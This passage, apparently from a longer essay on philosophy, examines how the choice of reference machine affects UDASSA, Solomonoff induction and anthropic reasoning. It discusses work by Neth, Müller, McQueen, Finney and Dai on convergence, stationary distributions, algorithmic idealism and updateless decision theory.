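The standard reply is that we have a lot of evidence, and that with enough of it the choice of machine stops mattering. The choice does stop mattering in Solomonoff induction, which uses a version of the distribution that counts programs whose output begins with the observations so far. Suppose a deterministic source μ produces the sequence. At each step, the predictor gives some probability to outcomes other than the one that happens. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that these probabilities, summed over all time, total at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the complexity of the source.

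For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693. On a machine where the source takes 40 more bits to describe, the limit rises by about 28, which is very little over a lifetime of observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a similar bound for random sources, but notes that the choice of prior can have a significant effect in the short term.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the conditions under which the priors from two machines converge. Both priors must give some probability to every finite sequence, and they must assign probability zero to the same events. The invariance theorem guarantees the second condition. If the two priors are then updated on the same growing sequence of data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero with probability 1, though not on every possible sequence.

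Agreement between machines may come too late to help with a particular prediction. Neth describes a natural machine on which an endless run of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, and a "gruesome" machine on which the reverse is true. After ten zeros, the two can make opposite predictions about the next bit. Seeing that bit will help correct whichever machine was wrong, but only for later predictions.

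In the anthropic cases, most evidence doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of machine, however much of it you have. Suppose two copies remember the same thirty years of life, and you want to know which one you are. At ten megabytes per second, a rate that Carlsmith uses as an example, thirty years comes to nearly 10^17 bits. That could easily be enough to overwhelm the translation constant between two familiar machines, but every bit is equally likely whichever copy you are, so it cannot change the odds between them.

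Repeating the Sleeping Beauty experiment doesn't help either. Over 1,000 runs, thirders and halfers both expect about 500 heads and about 1,500 awakenings, of which about 500 follow heads. They agree about everything an outside observer could count, but still disagree about how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes up, that the coin landed heads.

The philosopher's case is different, because an experiment can distinguish T1 from T2, and with strong enough results any two machines would give the same answer. But the philosopher claimed that the physicists needn't run the experiment, so they have to decide whether to accept that claim before they have any results.

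Someone who is copied repeatedly could gather evidence of the right kind. Suppose that you and all your successors are copied into rooms numbered 1 and 2, for 100 rounds, and that everyone learns their room number in each round. There are then 2^100 successors, and each possible sequence of room numbers has happened to one of them, including the sequence with room 1 every time. If the copying continues without end, the convergence theorem guarantees that the machines will come to agree on all sequences except a set with probability zero. But that probability comes from the machines' own distributions, so the guarantee already depends on a way of weighting the copies. People who disagree about how to weight copies have no reason to accept the guarantee as neutral.

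### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can compute the universal distribution, and its defenders generally answer this objection by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that the convergence reply also conflicts with this answer, because two approximations need not converge, even if the distributions they approximate do.

His argument relies on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any computable probability distribution p over infinite sequences of bits. Start a sequence with 0, and at every later step add a bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits so far. A program can generate this sequence, because it can compute p. But p gives the first n + 1 bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable distribution therefore gives zero probability to some computable sequence, whereas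 the universal distribution gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

Different approximations can rule out different sequences. For example, Neth considers a distribution that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and so gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros. Another computable distribution could give that sequence probability one. When two distributions differ in this way over which sequences are possible, the convergence theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of them must then give a positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

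Accepting only approximations that agree about what has probability zero would mean that they all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That would give up the attraction of the universal distribution, which is that it can be used to learn any computable pattern. Anyone who wants a guarantee that the choice of machine will eventually stop mattering therefore needs the uncomputable distribution itself rather than an approximation.

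Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only tools for estimating one's real probabilities, which are those of the universal distribution. He grants that this would solve the problem if someone could adopt an uncomputable prior. But he doubts that a physical reasoner could, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable priors.

Finney's version of UDASSA partly avoids the dilemma because he treats the measure as a fact about what exists, which nobody has to compute or adopt. He was still uneasy about the idea that we might experience the effects of an uncomputable formula. Convergence can show that people who start with different machines will eventually make the same predictions, but this is less useful to Finney. If two machines rank the same two experiences in opposite orders, at most one ranking can be a fact about what exists, and their users' eventual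 agreement doesn't determine which.

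## Attempts to choose a machine or do without choosing

Four days after naming the theory, Finney called the arbitrary choice of machine "a major flaw". In *is induction unformalizable?*, he hoped that further study would lead to a computational model "distinguished by its uniqueness and lack of ambiguity". Supporters haven't agreed on such a model. Some have looked for a machine natural enough to prefer, while others have tried to average over machines, claim only what holds on every machine, or treat the choice as a preference.

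### Natural machines

Most people would choose a machine with a short definition over one with the results of a million coin tosses built into it. Turing machines can be ranked by their number of states, and some universal ones have only a few states and symbols, but other models of computation, such as systems of rewriting rules, have no states to count. Machines of every kind could be compared by the lengths of their descriptions in a common language. But a language that can describe every machine is in effect another universal machine, and a different language could give a different ranking. Measuring each machine by its own standard doesn't help either, because any universal machine, including the one with the coin tosses, can simulate itself with an empty prefix.

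People might still recognise simple machines without being able to define simplicity, and that could be enough to exclude the worst choices. Excluding them also matters outside anthropics. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of machine can invalidate claims that AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with the universal distribution, acts optimally. But settling the disputes between SSA and SIA requires much closer agreement on the machine. A single bit matters in Beauty's case, and a 60-bit change in the relative description lengths of searches and addresses was enough to move the Presumptuous Philosopher's odds from even to a trillion to one. Two machines could differ by 60 bits and both look natural.

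One supporter of UDASSA suggested in an online discussion that, since our universe seems to follow quantum mechanics, perhaps the right machine is one on which quantum mechanics is easy to program. The supporter recognised that this is somewhat circular. The machine that makes your observations most probable has the known laws of physics as a basic operation, so physics looks simple only because you built it in. The supporter wondered whether a "pre-prior" over machines could balance a machine's simplicity against its fit with physics. But this pre-prior would need a measure of the simplicity of machines, which was already missing.

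We can also learn more from physics about the world part of the program than about the locator, which accounts for most of the difference between SSA and SIA. The laws of quantum mechanics don't determine whether coordinates take fewer bits to specify than a search for matching brains, or even provide a preferred origin for the coordinates.

The same supporter granted that for any computable compromise between "more copies count for more" and "more copies make no difference", some universal machine implements it. UDASSA therefore provides a set of possible answers but no single one. A sceptic offered to bet that the question of which machine is right would turn out to be misguided. The supporter declined but still expected the correct theory to resemble UDASSA in other ways.

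### Averaging over machines

If no machine is special, one could average the measures that different machines give to a string, but the result depends on how much weight each machine gets. A machine that reads one bit and then runs either U or V on the remaining input gives exactly the same measures as an equally weighted average of U and V, so averaging them is another way of choosing a universal machine.

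In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks for weights that depend only on how the machines are related. The machine with the coin tosses built in can imitate the natural one far more easily than the natural one can imitate it. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, so if machines imitated one another at random, they would rarely imitate an unnatural one.

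He makes this precise with a random walk. Take a universal computer C and fix its first input bit. What remains is a computer that runs on the rest of the input. Fixing the bit as 0 gives one such computer and fixing it as 1 gives another, and at least one of the two must be universal. If both are, a coin toss decides which comes next; if only one is, the walk moves to that one. The same step is then repeated from the new computer. A stationary distribution is a set of weights μ, adding up to 1, that another step leaves unchanged:

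μ(D) = Σ μ(C) · P(C → D), summed over every universal computer C.

With such weights, the machine-independent measure of a string x would be Σ μ(C) · m_C(x).

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs an endless series of them, M1, M2, M3 and so on. The computer Mi reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine; otherwise, it turns into the next computer in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3, so the chance of never leaving is

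(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.289.

The walk can reach M1 from any universal computer, and each time it does, it has at least this chance of never coming back. The probability of finding it at any particular computer falls to zero in the long run.

A stationary distribution can exist for a smaller set of computers. In Müller's example, one chooses a string u of at least two bits and a universal machine U, and admits only computers that reset to U whenever u appears in the input. The walk then keeps returning to one version of U, which has a weight of at least 2^(−|u|), or a quarter of the total if u is two bits long. The resulting average still covers infinitely many computers, but it depends on the choice of U.

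Restricting the set can remove some arbitrary preferences. Suppose that for every computer in the set, there is another that gives the same output with every 0 and 1 swapped. If the set has a stationary distribution, 10111 and 01000 then have the same probability, even though individual machines may favour one of them. But a set can't have too many such symmetries, because if they connected each string to infinitely many others, infinitely many strings would have the same probability, which could only be zero. UDASSA avoids the same difficulty with observer-moments only because its machine makes their weights unequal.

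Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence must fail too. If a set of computers has a stationary distribution, relabelling all their outputs by the same computable one-to-one rule gives another set that has one, with the probabilities moved to the new labels, so neither set is uniquely natural. He compares this to describing a box of gas, where one physicist might list the particles' positions first and another their velocities. For UDASSA, the corresponding choice is the format of the brain scan. A relabelling could even swap a particular scan with the one-bit string 0 and change nothing else, which would have much the same effect as building the scan into the machine.

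The argument for this broader conclusion does not prove it for every possible method. One could reply that swapping a brain scan with 0 is a much less natural relabelling than listing velocities first, but excluding unnatural relabellings in general would require a measure of their complexity, which again depends on a machine.

### Claims that hold on every machine

Müller's own theory, algorithmic idealism, leaves the dependence in place and counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. He published the first version in 2020. His *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) introduces the theory through a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate him after his death. The patient asks whether he will wake up in the simulation. His doctor calls this a "non-question", because they already know what will happen to the body and the computer. Müller thinks the question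 does have an answer, which is a probability.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate the theory, with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen as critic and Müller as advocate. According to the theory, you are a pattern of information, called a self state, which includes unconscious memories as well as present experience. Many brains may contain this pattern, but you aren't located in any of them. A law of nature gives the chance of each possible next state, and universal induction supplies the law. In a preliminary version, the bit model, each state is a binary string x, and the next state adds a bit b:

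chance of b after x = P_U(xb) / P_U(x),

where P_U is a normalised version of the universal distribution for outputs that grow one bit at a time.

UDASSA, by contrast, gives each observer-moment an absolute weight and doesn't link one moment to the next. In Dai's example, someone copies you and later copies the copy, leaving three of you. If the three final moments have equal measure, UDASSA assigns 1/3 to each. It doesn't determine whether, before the first copying, you should expect to end up as the original with probability 1/3 or 1/2. Chances of the next state do determine this. If each copying gives even chances, you have a 1/2 chance of ending up as the original and a 1/4 chance of ending up as each copy.

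In the bit model, you have to fix the machine in advance and keep it as new bits arrive, so you can't choose one with today's experience built into it. The predictions mainly concern states that contain a lot of information. Müller compares this restriction to perturbation theory in physics, which works only when certain quantities are "small". Physicists know how to use that method even though "small" has no exact definition. Müller concedes that the bit model "does not quite give you concrete numbers" for exotic cases. In the model, you choose a prior long before the exotic event, update it on everything you learn, and then use it to predict what you will experience.

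Fixing the machine in advance still leaves you to choose which machine to fix. Suppose someone is going to copy you into rooms 1 and 2, and machine U gives each room a chance of 1/2. Another machine reads one bit before running U on the rest of its input. If the bit is 1, it prints everything U prints. If the bit is 0, it stops before printing any record of your being copied into room 2. Room 2 therefore loses half its weight, and the chance of room 1 becomes 2/3. You could have fixed either machine years ago, and if nobody has copied you before, your memories give you no reason to prefer one.

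McQueen considers a surgeon who divides a brain and puts each half in a different body. He takes the theory to imply a chance of about 0.5 for each half, because the two futures are about equally compressible. That is a reasonable estimate on many machines, but it doesn't count as a prediction under the bit model's rule, because other universal machines give different chances.

The main application of Müller's theory is to Boltzmann brains. He rejects the question of whether you are one, as he would reject asking whether the number five is really the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. In his view, you can ask only what you will experience next. He argues that however many Boltzmann brains there are, ordinary experiences are much more likely than chaotic ones, because chaotic ones are hard to compress.

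The difficulty of compressing noise is only part of the explanation. A particular string of 100 noisy bits has a tiny chance, but there are nearly 2^100 such strings, and their chances add up. The total is small because a program has to specify that the regularities hold until now and then give way to noise. A machine can let a program specify this in few bits at one particular moment, but not at most moments of a long, orderly life, because total prediction error is limited. The prediction therefore holds on every machine for nearly all of such a life, but whether it holds for the next second can depend on the machine.

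McQueen's own objections concern what the theory's chances are chances of, not the choice of machine. If a self moves from state to state like a soul, only one of two copies can receive it, and the other has no self. If a self is a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen thinks this requires the physical world the theory leaves out. Müller replies that the theory needs only states, and that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

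McQueen also suggests that a Boltzmann brain might contain unconscious traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller answers that nearly all such brains would be almost uncorrelated with their surroundings. Both agree that more work is needed on what the chances mean and on how to make predictions when you know only part of your own state.

If UDASSA's supporters also asserted only what holds on every machine, they would have to give up most of their answers in the disputed cases. Beauty's credence could be 1/3, 1/2 or something else, and the philosopher's odds could be even or a trillion to one. Algorithmic idealism doesn't restore these answers. The bit model can't represent Beauty's case because it assumes that nobody forgets anything.

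Some claims about infinite worlds don't depend on the choice of machine, because the total weight of a world's locators is limited on every machine. Infinitely many copies therefore can't make you certain of tails under UDASSA, although they do under SIA. But the machine determines the population at which a world's weight stops growing, which may be far larger than the 10^36 observers in the Presumptuous Philosopher.

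UDASSA's defence against Boltzmann brains is less secure. One critic noted that a program could find an ordinary brain and then search the later chaos for the first exact copy of it. If the instruction to search takes 20 extra bits, the copy gets about a millionth of the original's weight. But on a machine that carries out this search by default, a program needs extra bits to stop at the original, so the copy could have more weight. Further experience would not correct this, since the two brains have the same experiences.

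### Machines as preferences

Dai moved away from UDASSA partly because he doubted that any kind of computer could capture ordinary induction. In his 2005 message *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell boxes that they say can determine whether any program will eventually stop. No Turing machine can do this, so someone who reasons with the universal distribution gives zero probability to the boxes being genuine, however many tests they pass. Even if a box has been right about every program up to some length, such a reasoner gives it a probability of only about 2^(−100) of being right about all programs up to 100 bits longer. A more powerful reference computer has the same problem, because there is always a still more powerful one that it rules out.

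Dai had earlier proposed replacing computer programs with descriptions in formal set theory. In a language with n symbols, each l-symbol description of an object adds n^(−l) to the object's measure. This measure allows for the aliens' boxes, but it gives zero to a device that can decide every statement of set theory, because no finite description in the language picks it out. Finney wasn't persuaded to go beyond ordinary computers. He wrote that the choice of machine was already a flaw and that adding more powerful devices made it "infinitely worse". Set theory wouldn't remove the arbitrary choice either, since the length of a description depends on which symbols the language starts with.

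In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai argued that he didn't need the probability of being a particular observer-moment. In his game with the ten-sided die and the 91 copies, he would bet against zero, because his family would then receive the money in nine times as many universes. He based this choice on the measure of the outcomes he cared about, not on his own measure. He thought the two were easy to confuse because they are proportional unless minds are copied, which nobody has been able to do.

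Finney replied by supposing that the 91 copies live on for days and become different people. The thought that you are probably one of them would then be compelling, yet you would still ignore it when betting for your family. He concluded that the example was flawed. Dai thought Finney's case supported his own view. If we calculate a probability and then ignore it, he asked, "why bother?" Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, pointed out that the answer depends on who gets the prize. If it goes to each copy separately, a bet on zero rewards 91 people in one universe, while a bet against it rewards one person in each of nine universes.

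Dai developed this approach into updateless decision theory. An agent using it chooses the policy with the best overall result across all possible worlds where something runs the same decision procedure, without first estimating which observer it is. The agent still needs to weight the worlds. Dai was undecided about whether such weights measure how much something exists or only how much he cares about it. He suggested the name "UDT-UMC" (updateless decision theory with a universal measure of care) for the version based on caring.

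If the measure represents how much you care about something, the choice of reference machine is a preference. Finney's worry that two machines "can't both be right" no longer applies, since two people can care about different things without either being mistaken. Choosing between locators then means deciding how to value copies. Suppose that each copy in the die game receives its own prize. With fixed-length addresses, you care about 91 copies 91 times as much as about one, so you bet on zero. With a list locator, you care about all 91 together only as much as you would about one, so you bet against it.

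Carlsmith objects that some of these preferences are wrong. He compares caring more about people with short locators to caring more about people with green hats or blond hair. Someone could do so consistently, he argues, but the others' suffering is just as real. He also finds the selfish version strange, because if you could be in any of the rooms, it is hard to see why you should care less about losing an arm in room 100 than in room 1. Calling the weights a preference doesn't answer him, because he objects to the preference itself.

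A supporter of the view that the measure represents caring can make exceptions, and Dai noted that a measure of care doesn't have to match the universal distribution exactly. Exceptions would help with another odd consequence, which is that a civilisation could increase its measure by building the biggest golden obelisk in the universe, because "next to the biggest obelisk" is a short locator. Someone who thinks the measure is a fact about what exists has to accept this, but a supporter of the caring view can decide not to care about obelisks.

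If you can correct the machine's weights whenever you disagree with them, it isn't clear why you need the machine. One critic suggests ranking universes by how dramatic they are, then giving half the total weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. Like weights based on mathematical simplicity, these have a finite sum, and the critic finds them about as compelling.
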